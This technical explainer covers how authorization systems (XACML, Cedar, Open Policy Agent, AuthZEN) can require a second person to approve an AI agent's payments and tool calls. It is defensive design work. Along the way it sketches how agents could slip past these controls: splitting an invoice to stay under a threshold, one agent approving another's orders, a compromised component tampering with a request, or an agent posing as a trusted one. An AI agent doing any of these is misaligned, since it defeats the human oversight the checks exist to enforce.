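# Requiring a second person's approval through an AI agent's authorization checks

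## How an authorization check can ask for a second person

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool call is one request by the agent to a function or service, together with its arguments, such as a request to search a particular mailbox, delete a file, or pay an invoice. Companies that let agents make such calls usually put an authorization check in front of the tools. The simplest check either permits or refuses a call. But a company may want to allow some actions, such as large payments, only after a second person approves them. The check then needs a third outcome, which permits the call once that person has approved it.

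Suppose Alice buys supplies for a manufacturer. She tells her purchasing agent to settle the month's invoices, and the agent tries to call a payment tool with a supplier's account number and an amount of €18,000. Under the company's policy, any payment above €10,000 needs the consent of a finance manager, here Bob. The policy enforcement point (PEP) intercepts the call before it reaches the bank and describes it in an authorization request to the policy decision point (PDP). The PDP evaluates the company's policies and returns an answer, which the PEP carries out. Alice is the subject of the request, the identity on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent is the actor, the identity that makes the call. Bob is the approver, but he is not in the first request because nobody has asked him yet.

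Only the enforcement point controls the payment tool, and it relies on the decision point for policy. The decision point therefore has to send it the requirement for Bob's approval in a form it can act on. If that form is poorly chosen, the payment can go through before Bob knows about it.

### Maker-checker

The company's rule is an example of maker-checker, in which one person starts an action and a different person approves it before it takes effect. Banks also call this dual authorisation or the four-eyes principle. A clerk who can enter a payment but not release it needs an accomplice to steal. The rule also catches honest mistakes, such as an extra zero, because the person checking the payment didn't type it.

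Auditors like maker-checker for a more practical reason. They cannot re-examine every payment a bank makes, so they take a sample and test whether the control operated by looking for two different people in the record. If the same person appears in both places, the control failed, even if the payment itself was fine.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, issued a consultation report titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It lists steps that institutions take when agents execute transactions, especially with customers' funds. One step is "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". Others are keeping an audit trail and denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a human has to execute the payment. The Board also suggests looking into cases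 where people approve whatever an agent recommends, which it calls rubber-stamping.

That first item allows either human approval or dual authorisation, and only dual authorisation requires Bob. Alice could supply "human approval" herself by clicking a button to confirm what her own agent proposes. The Board sets no threshold and describes no mechanism. One respondent to the consultation, Design Pty, objected that the draft treats human approval as a control without addressing how anyone creates an approval, provides evidence of it or later verifies it.

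The Board published its final version on 15 October 2026. In it, the Board tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the practices remain voluntary, so a bank that requires a second person to approve its agents' payments does so under its own policy or local law.

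### Obligations in XACML 3.0

Policy languages partly addressed this problem long before AI agents. The standards body OASIS publishes XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), an XML language for access policies that dates from 2003. In version 3.0, a decision point returns one of four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) or Indeterminate (the evaluation failed with an error). None of these means that a second person must approve the request, but the decision point can send obligations and advice along with its decision.

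An obligation is an instruction that the enforcement point must carry out together with the decision. Policy authors can attach one to a rule, a policy or a set of policies, and they specify whether Permit or Deny triggers it, according to webfarmr.eu's *What is a XACML Obligation?*. For Alice's payment, an author could write a rule that permits payments above €10,000 and add an obligation, triggered by Permit, to get a finance manager's approval. If the final decision is Deny, for example because the supplier is on a blocklist, the decision point leaves out that obligation, so Bob doesn't get a request to approve a payment that cannot go ahead.

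An obligation can also go missing by accident. XACML lets policy authors choose how to combine rules, and under the "first-applicable" method, the first rule that fits the request determines the result. Suppose the first rule permits purchasing staff to pay any registered supplier, and the second permits large payments with Bob's approval. Alice's request fits the first rule, so the decision point never reaches the second and returns a Permit without the obligation to get Bob's approval.

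Advice looks much like an obligation, but an enforcement point may ignore it. Advice attached to a Permit therefore cannot hold a payment back. A hint such as "a finance manager can approve this" can safely be attached to a Deny, because the payment is still refused if the enforcement point ignores the hint. Advice and obligations are similar enough that OASIS's draft of XACML 4.0 merges them into a single element called Notice, with an attribute to mark which notices are obligations.

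What happens when an enforcement point receives an obligation that it does not recognise or cannot carry out? OASIS describes three kinds of enforcement point, and the answer differs for each:

- A base enforcement point may let the call through on a Permit only if it understands the obligations and "can and will discharge" them. The wording for Deny is parallel: it refuses only if it can carry out the obligations. Read literally, this leaves the outcome open when a Deny arrives with an obligation that it cannot carry out.
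- A deny-biased enforcement point lets the call through on the same terms and refuses in every other case.
- A permit-biased enforcement point refuses only on a Deny whose obligations it can carry out. Everything else goes through, including a Permit with an approval obligation that the component has never seen before.

An approval obligation on a Permit holds the payment back at a base or deny-biased enforcement point but gives no protection at a permit-biased one. Only the first two kinds must refuse access if they fail to carry out an obligation on a Permit, though the usual summary, which webfarmr.eu also gives, states this rule for enforcement points in general.

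Approval is an awkward obligation even for an enforcement point that works correctly. An enforcement point can usually carry out an obligation by itself, such as writing a log entry or sending an email, but it cannot guarantee that Bob will approve. XACML also has no standard obligation that means "obtain approval", so the policy's writer and the enforcement point's developer have to agree on its name, on what counts as fulfilling it, and on the requirement that it come before the payment. A separate OASIS profile uses obligations to support separation of duties by recording who has already done what.

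XACML can also require a second person without using an obligation. According to OASIS, a high-value financial transaction may need approval from more than one individual, each acting in a different capacity, and for that reason a request can describe several subjects, each in its own category. Users can define further categories, so a company could add one for approvers. The enforcement point would then send a request that names both Alice and Bob, and a rule would permit the payment only if both are present and are different people. This works once Bob has approved, but it doesn't instruct the enforcement point to seek his approval.

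### Four ways to express "approval needed"

Policy languages and products represent the answer "Bob must approve first" in four main ways. The responses below are simplified. The last column shows what happens when an enforcement point reads only the basic verdict and its developers never planned for approvals.

| Form | Response | Result without approval support |
|---|---|---|
| Permit with an obligation | `{"decision": "Permit", "obligations": ["get-approval"]}` | The payment goes out |
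| Denial with a reason | `{"decision": "Deny", "reason": "approval-required"}` | The payment stops |
| Third verdict | `{"decision": "Ask", "approver": "bob"}` | Depends on how the code treats unknown values |
| Error with a challenge | `403 {"error": "approval-required", "challenge": "c-7f31"}` | The call fails |

The one advantage of a permit with an obligation is that the decision point evaluates the policy only once. But this also means that if Bob takes three days to answer, the enforcement point acts on a three-day-old Permit, and the supplier may have been added to the blocklist in the meantime. The decision point's log also shows a Permit for a payment that Bob may have rejected.

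A denial with a reason is safer, because a component that ignores the reason still blocks the payment. The drawback is that a denial can now mean either "never" or "not yet". An agent that receives a bare refusal may give up or look for another way to finish its task, such as splitting the invoice into two payments of €9,000. A requestable denial, which the AuthZEN approval profile uses, reduces this problem by stating that an approval process could change the answer. After Bob agrees, the enforcement point sends a new request that includes his approval, and the decision point checks the policy again. If the supplier was added to the blocklist while Bob was deciding, this second check blocks the payment.

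A third verdict is the easiest to read, and probably what most people would design from scratch. Every component that handles the verdict has to support it, and the system needs a rule for when policies disagree. Presumably "deny" should take precedence over "ask", and "ask" over "permit". XACML's combining methods cover only its own four decisions, so each system with a third verdict has to define this order itself.

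The error with a challenge usually comes from the service that the agent calls, such as the bank, rather than from the company's own decision point. This suits cases where the owner of the service sets the approval rule and does not trust every caller to apply it. Services already use challenges for step-up authentication, in which the same user has to prove their identity again or more strongly. Alice could answer that kind of challenge herself, so a challenge meant for Bob has to state that a different person must answer it.

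### What Cedar and Open Policy Agent can return

In practice the policy engine often makes the choice. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, returns Allow or Deny, along with the identifiers of the policies that determined the result and a list of any evaluation errors. It has no obligations and no third verdict. The natural fit is a denial with a reason, where the identifier of the policy serves as the reason:

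```
@approval("finance-manager")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 10000 }
unless { context has approver && context.approver != principal };
```

The first line is an annotation, which doesn't affect the evaluation. The rest forbids payments above 10,000 unless the request names an approver other than the principal, Cedar's term for whoever makes the request. A full policy would also check that the approver is a finance manager. Alice's first request names no approver, so Cedar returns Deny with the identifier of this policy. The enforcement point looks up the annotation, contacts Bob and tries again with his name in the request.

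Cedar lists every "forbid" policy that matched, so if the list also includes the blocklist policy, there is no point in asking Bob. A "forbid" policy can only block a payment; another policy has to permit it. The first Deny does not show whether one would, so Bob may approve a payment that Cedar then refuses.

A developer could instead annotate a "permit" policy and treat the annotation as an obligation. But any code that checks only for Allow would then pay without waiting for the second person's approval, so the "forbid" version seems clearly better.

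Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, has no such limit. Its policies, written in a language called Rego, can produce any JSON value, such as true or false, the string "ask", or an object with a verdict, a reason and a list of possible approvers. It can express the first three forms directly, and a service can turn its output into the fourth. The engine attaches no meaning to these values, so the enforcement point's developers have to decide what "ask" does. They also have to handle a response with no result, which the engine returns when no rule produces a value. The safe choice is to treat that as a refusal.

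### Who started the payment, and who checks?

All of this gets a request to an approver, but it doesn't yet guarantee that the approver is a second person. The last line of the Cedar policy above compares the approver with the principal, so if the principal is Alice, she can't approve her own payment. But a Cedar request has exactly one principal, and a developer could reasonably make it the agent, since the agent makes the call. Alice can then approve the payment herself, because her name differs from the agent's. Cedar returns Allow, and the record shows two identities even though only one person was involved.

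The fix is to compare the approver with the initiator, meaning the person or people behind the request, whether they act directly or through an agent. The enforcement point could take Alice's identity from her login, never from anything the agent writes, and add it to the request as `context.initiator` for the policy to compare with the approver. However, Cedar skips any policy whose evaluation produces an error, so if the request names an approver but omits the initiator, Cedar skips the "forbid" policy and the payment may go through. A schema that makes the initiator mandatory prevents this, as long as the system checks each request against it.

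Who belongs in that field is partly a matter of policy. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Taken literally, that could let a firm count the agent as the maker and Alice as the checker. The Board dropped the line in October, explaining that agents "do not reason like humans", as quoted in The Express Tribune, but that doesn't settle who the maker is. Given the purpose of maker-checker, Alice seems to be the maker, because if she could both direct the agent and approve what it does, she could steal without an accomplice. The maker is harder to identify if Bob drew up the list of invoices that Alice handed to the agent, or if the agent runs every month on a schedule that a former colleague set up.

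Some component also has to compare the initiator with the approver. The decision point does this in the Cedar example, but the enforcement point, a separate approval service or the bank could do it instead. The component needs both identities, and a bank that receives only the company's credentials cannot tell whether Alice or Bob was behind the agent. An evaluation of any system said to require a second person therefore has to establish who counts as the initiator and which component compares that person with the approver.

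## The XACML separation-of-duties profile: obligations that record who acted

A policy decision point normally keeps no record of earlier requests. When someone asks to approve a purchase order, it cannot determine who raised that order unless the request includes this information. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024) solves this by using an obligation to record actions rather than to get approval. The obligation requires the enforcement point to store who did what and attach that record to every later request about the same order. A policy can then refuse an approval from the person who raised the order.

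Steven Legg of ViewDS Identity Solutions edited the profile, and the XACML committee published it on 30 January 2024 as a Committee Specification, a level below a full OASIS Standard. OASIS called it "fully ready for testing and implementation" in *Two XACML Committee Specifications approved*.

The profile treats approval as a separate action. The enforcement point sends one authorization request when an employee raises an order and another when somebody tries to approve it. The profile leaves finding and notifying an approver to the surrounding application or a workflow engine.

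### Why the profile records actions instead of roles

Many companies separate duties by giving one role permission to raise orders and another permission to approve them, and they stop anyone from holding both at once. If the system checks for conflicts only when an administrator assigns a role, an employee can raise an order on Monday, move to the approving role on Tuesday and approve the same order. Some systems instead let people hold both roles but activate only one per session. This works only if the session lasts as long as the whole task, which may take weeks.

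A role-based method would also require people to get all their permissions through roles, but XACML policies can use any attribute, such as a department or the price of an order. OASIS therefore treats conflicting roles as a proxy for conflicting actions and bases the profile on the actions.

### What the enforcement point stores

The main obligation, `add-history`, comes with a Permit and contains one action history record. This is the record in OASIS's example after an employee named Bob raises purchase order 32154:

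| Field | Status | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Required | The order's web address, ending in 32154 |
| Action | Recommended | `raise` |
| Subject | Recommended | `bob@example.com` |
| Constraint | Required | `purchase-order` |
| Transaction | Required | The order's web address again |
| Time limit | Optional | None |

The constraint identifies which separation rule the record belongs to, since one resource can fall under several. The transaction identifier distinguishes sequences of actions that overlap in time. Each order is a single transaction, so the example reuses the order's address as the identifier. Policy authors can add their own fields, and the example includes Bob's department, Finance.

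It is a little surprising that the profile only recommends recording the subject. A record without one can show that somebody raised the order, but it can't help establish whether the approver is a different person.

For each later request about the order, the enforcement point must attach every active record it holds for that resource. The policy then selects the relevant records by filtering on the constraint and the transaction. OASIS has the enforcement point store the records because it is generally closest to the system that already stores the order. If a record names two different resources, the enforcement point must leave its history unchanged and deny access.

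The other obligation, `end-history`, specifies a resource, a constraint and a transaction. The enforcement point must stop sending the matching records and may delete them. A policy typically returns this obligation with the Permit for the last action in a sequence, or when a user cancels the transaction.

The time limit covers transactions that nobody finishes. If several records in a transaction have time limits, the latest one applies, so a policy author can set a fixed deadline in the first record or extend the deadline with each step. After the deadline, the enforcement point may discard the records but doesn't have to, and the wording doesn't clearly forbid it from sending them. The example policies don't compare the limit with the current time, so a policy author who needs a strict deadline should add a rule for it.

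### Purchase order 32154

In OASIS's example, Bob, an accountant in Finance, orders a $30 calculator, and Alice, the head of that department, approves the order. Their roles are reversed from the payment described earlier. The policy combines its six rules with the "deny-overrides" method, under which one Deny overrides any number of Permits.

1. **Bob raises the order.** The request contains no history, so `raise-only-once`, which blocks a second attempt to raise the same order, doesn't apply. The rule `raise-purchase-order` lets any employee with an address at example.com raise an order, and it decides this step. The decision point returns Permit with the `add-history` obligation, and the enforcement point stores the record.
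2. **Bob tries to approve it.** The enforcement point attaches the record to his request. The order exists and nobody has approved it yet, so the rules `approve-only-raised` and `approve-only-once` don't apply. The rule `not-raised-by-approver` looks for a record whose action is `raise` and whose subject matches the person now asking to approve. It finds Bob in both places, and the decision point returns Deny.
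3. **Alice tries to approve it.** The enforcement point attaches the same record, but its subject is Bob, so `not-raised-by-approver` doesn't apply. The rule `approve-purchase-order` requires a department head from the same department as the person who raised the order. Alice qualifies, and the decision point returns Permit with a second `add-history` obligation, which records her approval.

Bob's failed attempt is a weak test of `not-raised-by-approver`, because he isn't a department head and no rule would have permitted his approval anyway. A better test is for Alice to raise an order and try to approve it herself, because she meets every condition of `approve-purchase-order` and only `not-raised-by-approver` blocks her approval. If Finance has only one head, nobody can approve her orders until the company names another approver.

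The rule `approve-only-raised` checks that an order was raised before it is approved, and it also protects against a lost history. If the enforcement point ignored the obligation in step 1, Bob's later request would arrive without a record of the order being raised, and `not-raised-by-approver` would have nothing to match. The policy would still refuse the request, because `approve-only-raised` denies any approval that lacks this record. Nobody could then approve the order, which is annoying but much safer than the payment that goes out when a permit-biased enforcement point ignores an obligation to get approval.

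The example uses neither `end-history` nor a time limit, so the enforcement point must keep both records until the company removes the order. An auditor can use them to see who raised the order and who approved it. Bob's attempt to approve his own order isn't in these records, because the Deny comes with no obligation to record anything. A company that wants to know about such attempts has to log them separately.

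### How an approval leads to a withdrawal

A second example in the profile is closer to an agent's payment, because the approval leads to a further action. Carol, an accountant, requests a withdrawal of 87,456 from the payroll account. Fifteen minutes later Dave requests one of 91,345 from the same account. The decision point gives each request its own transaction identifier and a time limit of three days.

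The next day Bob approves Carol's request, quoting its transaction identifier. The enforcement point attaches both Carol's and Dave's records, and the policy ignores Dave's. The rule `not-requested-by-approver` doesn't stop Bob, because Carol made the request. Half an hour later Carol asks to make the withdrawal. The rule `make-withdrawal` finds Bob's approval in the history and returns a Permit with `end-history`. Once the enforcement point removes the records, Carol can't use the same approval again.

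Anyone who copies this policy needs to correct the line that selects the relevant records. It reads the account's identifier from the attributes of the action, but the sample requests list the identifier among the attributes of the resource. As printed, the filter matches no records, so `approve-only-requested` would refuse Bob's approval.

Even with that line corrected, the policy has no rule that denies a withdrawal before approval. If Carol skips Bob's approval, `make-withdrawal` doesn't apply and the decision point returns NotApplicable. A deny-biased enforcement point blocks the withdrawal, but a permit-biased one lets it through. A rule that explicitly denies unapproved withdrawals would solve this. Its identifier could also serve as a reason for the refusal, whereas an agent can't tell from NotApplicable that approval is missing.

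The policy also doesn't check the amount. Carol's first request includes it, but the policy doesn't copy it into the history record or check it when she makes the withdrawal. Bob's approval is therefore tied only to a transaction identifier, and this policy would let Carol request a larger sum under the same identifier. The example lacks approval binding, the link that makes an approval valid only for the request that was approved. A policy author could add it by storing the amount and recipient as extra fields and comparing them at the withdrawal. Approval binding seems especially important for agents, which may change a tool call's arguments between attempts.

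### Enforcement points that cannot keep a history

Many enforcement points have nowhere to store these records, or no code for handling the obligations. OASIS allows an intermediary between the enforcement point and the decision point to do the work for them. It handles each request in four steps:

1. It receives the authorization request and looks up any records for the resource.
2. It adds those records to the request and forwards it to the decision point.
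3. It reads the response and carries out any `add-history` or `end-history` obligation, changing the decision to Deny if necessary.
4. It removes those obligations and passes the response on.

The enforcement point then receives a decision without any history obligations. This also helps when several enforcement points protect the same resource but cannot share their records, which is likely with agents. An agent might raise an order through a tool gateway, and the department head might approve it in a finance application that has its own enforcement point. If only the gateway keeps a record, the finance application has none to send, and `approve-only-raised` blocks every approval. A shared intermediary avoids this.

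However, an intermediary may not detect that an order has been deleted, because the deletion might not involve an authorization request. OASIS recommends time limits so that old records don't accumulate. If an order waits longer than expected, the record needed for its approval can expire first, and the approver is then refused for a reason unrelated to their authority.

The decision point relies on the stored history, whichever component stores it, and the profile defines no signature for checking a record. Suppose Alice, the department head, raises an order. If someone deletes the record that she raised it, `approve-only-raised` still blocks her approval, but if someone replaces her name in the record with Bob's, she can approve her own order. An agent should therefore have no write access to the store.

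XACML's successor, OASIS's draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), may make the history records easier to support. The records use a data type for nested entities that comes from a separate profile, and according to committee minutes from autumn 2025, the editor added the normative parts of that profile to the new core specification. The obligations would not become easier to support, because the draft still contains no standard ones.

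### One person with several accounts

The rule `not-raised-by-approver` compares identifiers, so it works only if each person has exactly one. OASIS warns that a user could get around the separation by raising an order from one account and approving it from another. Shared accounts and identifiers that change cause the same problem. If Bob's email address changes after he raises an order but before he approves it, the two identifiers no longer match.

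Administrators can try to prevent duplicate and shared accounts, or allow only a tightly controlled type of account to access the protected resources. They can also keep a list of each user's past and alternative identifiers so the decision point can check them all. OASIS's clearest advice is to use a unique identifier that never changes, such as an employee number, in the history record. A person can then have several accounts, as long as the accounts all share that identifier.

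OASIS adds that a policy should deny access if the chosen identifier is missing, but its own purchase-order policy doesn't do this. Suppose an approval request gives a job title and a department but no email address. The rule `not-raised-by-approver` finds no match, while `approve-purchase-order` checks only the title and the department, so the decision point returns Permit. As with the initiator in the Cedar policy described earlier, the policy author has to make the identifier mandatory.

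### When an agent raises the order

The profile doesn't mention AI agents, but the purchase-order policy is easy to test with one. Suppose Alice, still the head of Finance, tells her purchasing agent to order a printer. The agent has its own account, `purchasing-agent@example.com`, with Finance as its department. Any subject with an example.com address may raise an order, so the agent qualifies.

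If the enforcement point names the agent as the subject, the history record contains the agent's address. When Alice then asks to approve the order, the rule `not-raised-by-approver` compares her address with the agent's and finds no match, and `approve-purchase-order` permits the approval because she heads the department in the record. Alice has approved her own order, just as she could approve her own payment in the Cedar example when the agent was the principal.

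If the enforcement point names Alice as the subject, the record contains her address and `not-raised-by-approver` rejects her approval, without any change to the policy.

The XACML documents support naming Alice. The profile describes the subject in a history record as the end user who requested access. The example policy copies that identity from a category called "access-subject", which the core OASIS standard defines as the entity that initiated the request, the first in a chain. Another category, "intermediary-subject", covers an entity through which the request passed, which fits the agent well.

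With an agent at the end of the chain, an earlier definition of the access-subject would have put the agent in the record instead. It defined the access-subject as the last entity in the chain, the one "directly requesting access". In January 2003 Hal, a committee member who had written that definition, reported the mistake in *Error in description of access-subject* and proposed the wording that OASIS now uses.

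Developers may not follow the definition, though. The enforcement point receives the agent's credentials, so putting Alice's identity in the subject field requires a trustworthy link from the agent back to her. That link is harder to establish when one agent calls another.

OASIS's advice about duplicate accounts applies almost directly, because an agent that works only for Alice is in effect another account of hers. If the agent's account has her employee number and the policy compares employee numbers, Alice can't approve the agent's orders. An agent that serves a whole department can't have everyone's number on its account, so the enforcement point has to take the number from each task.

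Comparing employee numbers also helps when one agent checks another. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a financial services example from Microsoft guidance, in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. It also quotes an industry analysis that says humans cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose Alice has a purchasing agent and a checking agent, and the company lets the checking agent approve orders. `not-raised-by-approver` rejects the approval if the records identify both agents by Alice's employee number, but not if they use the agents' own names, because those differ. The checking agent may still catch mistakes, but it doesn't count as a second person.

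Approvals have a similar problem. If Bob's agent sends an approval with Bob as the subject, the history shows that Bob approved the order, although he may never have seen it. A policy could deny any `approve` request that contains an intermediary-subject, so that people have to approve orders directly. When an agent raises an order, the policy could also store the agent's identity in an extra field, so that an auditor can see both the person and the software.

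These checks need to run where agents make their calls. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may use, has a rule much like `not-raised-by-approver`. In its governed mode, someone who writes a version of a document may not publish that version. The system enforces this in the programming interface that changes a document's status, not in the user interface. A disabled "Approve" button might stop Alice, but it wouldn't stop an agent that calls the programming interface directly.

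## The AuthZEN approval profile: a denial that can become an approval request

OASIS's separation-of-duties profile lets a policy reject the wrong approver, but other software has to find the right one and request approval. The AuthZEN working group at the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind the login protocol OpenID Connect, is drafting a standard for that process. The draft, AuthZEN's approval profile, defines how an enforcement point turns a denial into an approval request, waits for the result and then queries the decision point again. It extends an interface that AuthZEN finished in January 2026.

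### The Authorization API: true or false, plus context

The Authorization API 1.0 defines the messages that an enforcement point and a decision point exchange, whatever policy language the decision point uses. The OpenID Foundation's members approved it by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to the Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). Later versions can add to the API but not change what it already defines.

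A request names a subject, an action and a resource, and can add context such as the time. The answer has one required field, `decision`, which is `true` or `false`. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) forbids the enforcement point from letting a call go ahead when `decision` is `false`.

The decision point can also include a `context` object in its answer and put almost anything in it. Gazitt and colleagues mention reasons, obligations and instructions for step-up authentication, but they leave the format and meaning to whoever builds the system. In their step-up example, the decision is `false` and the context lists the kind of login the user needs.

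If an approval requirement were attached to `true`, an enforcement point could miss it and allow the action, as it could with a permit that carries an obligation. Receivers must ignore fields they don't know, and an enforcement point that doesn't understand the context of a `true` may reject the decision but doesn't have to. A third verdict is impossible because the decision field is a boolean. Of the four forms described earlier, that leaves a denial with a reason as the safest option.

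The working group has also discussed formal obligations. Babeanu (2026), in *Thursday Meeting agenda + Pull requests*, listed a proposal to add them in a version 1.1. In the mailing-list thread *Obligations and Advices*, one participant suggested that an enforcement point should change the decision to `false` if it can't carry out an obligation. Gazitt (2026) replied that obligations should be optional and probably belong in a separate profile, and that each side would need a way to find out whether the other supports them.

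### What the profile adds

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) instead lets a denial become an approval request. Karl McGuinness, an independent author, published the text as an individual draft in May 2026, and the working group adopted it that month. Draft 1 followed in June and seems to be the latest version. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced the profile with an example much like Alice's, in which an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a threshold amount, a manager approves the payment, and the decision point evaluates the policy again before the payment goes ahead.

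The profile defines the format of a requestable denial. It also introduces an access request service, which accepts the approval request, obtains a decision and reports the result. This service can be part of the decision point, a governance platform the company already uses, or an independent product.

Each company still has to supply its own approval rules, choose its approvers and build the screen where they see requests. The profile also doesn't cover missing information. If a policy depends on a supplier's country, the enforcement point can look it up and repeat the authorization check without involving an approver.

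### From the first denial to the second decision

McGuinness includes an example with an AI agent that works for a user named Alice. The agent is preparing a contract renewal report and wants to search the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system. At 15:00 on 12 May, the enforcement point asks whether Alice may invoke the tool `crm.search_accounts`, and it names the agent as the actor. The decision point refuses (this and the later messages are shortened):

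```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_01HX...",
    "reason": "agent_authority_missing",
    "access_request": {
      "expires_at": "2026-05-12T15:10:00Z",
      "binding_token": "eyJhbGci...",
      "template": "agent_tool_class_approval"
    }
  }
}
```

The `access_request` object makes the denial requestable. Without it, the enforcement point must treat the denial as one it cannot take to an approver, whatever else the context contains. The ten-minute limit applies only to submitting the request, so the approver can take much longer.

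The enforcement point now sends an access request to the service. It copies the subject, action and resource from the denied request and returns the identifiers of the denial unchanged:

```
{
  "subject": {"type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com"},
  "action": {"name": "invoke"},
  "resource": {"type": "tool", "id": "crm.search_accounts"},
  "context": {"business_justification": "Assembling Q2 renewal report..."},
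  "client": {"actor": {"type": "ai_agent", "id": "agent_renewal_assistant_v3"}},
  "denial": {
    "binding_token": "eyJhbGci...",
    "evaluation_id": "eval_01HX...",
    "expires_at": "2026-05-12T15:10:00Z"
  }
}
```

In this example, the agent's runtime, the software that runs the agent, acts as the enforcement point and submits the justification, so the approver may be reading a reason the agent wrote. McGuinness forbids enforcement points from making up values for required fields, but the service can't easily check whether a justification about a renewal report is true.

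The service replies with a task handle containing an identifier, a status (initially `pending`) and an address for checking progress. The agent can store the handle and do other work, and another process can pick up the task after a restart if it can prove it is authorised. Each submission should have an idempotency key, a label that identifies retries, so that the approver gets only one request even if the agent's runtime sends it five times.

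While the enforcement point waits, it can check the status every few seconds at first and then less often, down to about once a minute. It can also give the service an address to notify. A request that nobody approves may end as `denied`, `expired`, `cancelled` or `failed`, and the enforcement point must treat any status it doesn't recognise as not approved.

The agent's owner approves the request at 17:30, and the service returns this result:

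```
{
  "task": {"status": "approved"},
  "result": {
    "mode": "reevaluate",
    "approval": {
      "id": "apr_01HX...",
      "approved_until": "2026-05-19T17:30:00Z",
      "state": "eyJhbGci..."
    }
  }
}
```

The tool is still blocked. The enforcement point has to repeat its original authorization request with the `approval` object added to the context. The agent can search the CRM only after the decision point checks the approval, applies the current policy and returns `true`.

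### Why approval alone doesn't grant access

In *Authorization denied is no longer enough*, McGuinness describes what often happens without such a protocol. An agent gets stuck, somebody receives a Slack message and clicks "approve" after a quick look, and someone widens an allowlist to let the agent through. Nobody removes the new entry, so the agent still has access long after the reason for it has gone.

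Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because the facts can change between the check and the action. Re-evaluation makes the gap much shorter, as in the earlier case of the supplier blocklisted while Bob was deciding. A brief gap remains between the second decision and the payment, so the enforcement point should request that decision just before it makes the call.

Re-evaluation also means that the policy still determines whether the request is allowed. The service reports that somebody approved the request, and the decision point treats this as one more fact, like a job title or a department. The decision point doesn't have to keep the first request open for days, and the extra policy check takes very little time compared with waiting for a person to answer.

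If the second decision is also `false`, the decision point should explain what the enforcement point can do next. The draft defines five reasons:

| Reason | What happened | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | The approval ran out, or somebody revoked it | Request approval again |
| `out_of_scope` | The approval is valid but doesn't cover this call | Request approval again |
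| `grant_pending` | Another system hasn't yet set up the access | Retry later |
| `policy_denied` | Current policy forbids the call despite the approval | Stop |
| `approval_unverifiable` | The decision point can't verify the approval | Stop |

These codes seem especially useful for agents. An agent that gets only `false` after an approval might keep sending Bob the same request, even though the supplier is on a blocklist and his approval can't change the decision.

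The OpenID Foundation compares the profile to Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol in which a user confirms something outside the application, for example on a phone. McGuinness argues that CIBA can't replace the profile, because CIBA asks a user to authenticate or consent and then issues an access token. For Alice's payment, that user would normally be Alice, so the company would still need Bob's approval.

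### What the binding token covers

The enforcement point carries the denial to the access request service and later carries the approval to the decision point. If it is faulty or compromised, it could change either one on the way. For example, it might get a requestable denial for a harmless document and use that denial to ask for approval of a payment.

The service therefore has to check that each access request matches a real denial. If it shares a database with the decision point, it can look up the `evaluation_id`. Otherwise, the decision point issues a binding token, which is signed data that the enforcement point must pass on unchanged.

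McGuinness recommends putting the denied subject, action, resource and relevant context directly into the token, so that the service can compare them with the access request. A token can instead contain a hash, a short fingerprint of the same data:

`binding_hash = base64url(SHA-256(JCS({subject, resource, action, context})))`

JCS is a standard way to write JSON so that the same data always produces the same bytes. The service calculates the hash from the access request it received. If the enforcement point has changed even one digit of an account number in that data, the hashes differ and the service must reject the request.

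The token should also have an expiry time and a unique identifier, which helps the service detect a token sent twice. A token in the common JSON Web Token format must name the service it is meant for. The sample token in the CRM example breaks this rule because, when decoded, it contains only the evaluation identifier and the class `crm_tools`. A service that follows the draft would have to reject it.

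The token covers only the parts of the context that the decision point lists as relevant. If it lists none, the token covers only the subject, action and resource. Suppose Alice's agent wants to pay €18,000, and the amount is in the context but the decision point doesn't list it as relevant. The enforcement point could send an access request for €1,800, and Bob's approval of that smaller sum would still match the larger payment. The draft requires the decision point to list everything relevant, but it's easy to leave something out.

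The amount and the account number are safer in the action's `properties` field, because the token covers the whole action. The CRM example names the search tool but leaves out what the agent wants to search for, so even an approval for exactly this request would cover any search with that tool.

### Swapped and reused approvals

The decision point makes similar checks when the approval comes back. It must confirm that the approval belongs to this caller, subject, action, resource and relevant context, and that it hasn't expired or been revoked. A known approval identifier isn't enough by itself. An agent that obtains Bob's approval for one supplier's invoice can't use it to pay another supplier, as long as the request identifies the supplier in a field the approval covers.

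If the decision point can't look up the approval in a shared database, the service has to send proof, usually signed data, in the `state` field. If the proof includes an approval identifier, that identifier must match the one outside the proof, which stops an enforcement point from combining a genuine proof with a different approval. Signed proof must also name the decision point it is for, so nobody can reuse it at another one.

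These rules limit an approval by time and scope, but not by the number of uses. If Bob approves a payment and the approval is valid until evening, the agent could make the same payment twice, because both requests match the approval. In OASIS's withdrawal example, the `end-history` obligation removed the approval after one use. A company using the AuthZEN profile needs its own rule to prevent this, or a payment tool that rejects an invoice it has already paid.

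### Checking which agent made the call

The binding token leaves out one part of the subject, the `act` field, which identifies the agent. McGuinness excludes it because the enforcement point may move the agent's identity to another field. In the CRM example, the agent moves from the subject in the first request to `client.actor` in the access request. A strict comparison would reject this harmless change.

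But this also means the token doesn't prove which agent made the call. Suppose Alice has a well-tested purchasing agent and an experimental one. The experimental agent tries to make a payment, gets a denial, and submits an access request that names the purchasing agent. The request passes the binding check, and Bob may approve a payment he would have questioned if he had known which agent was trying to make it.

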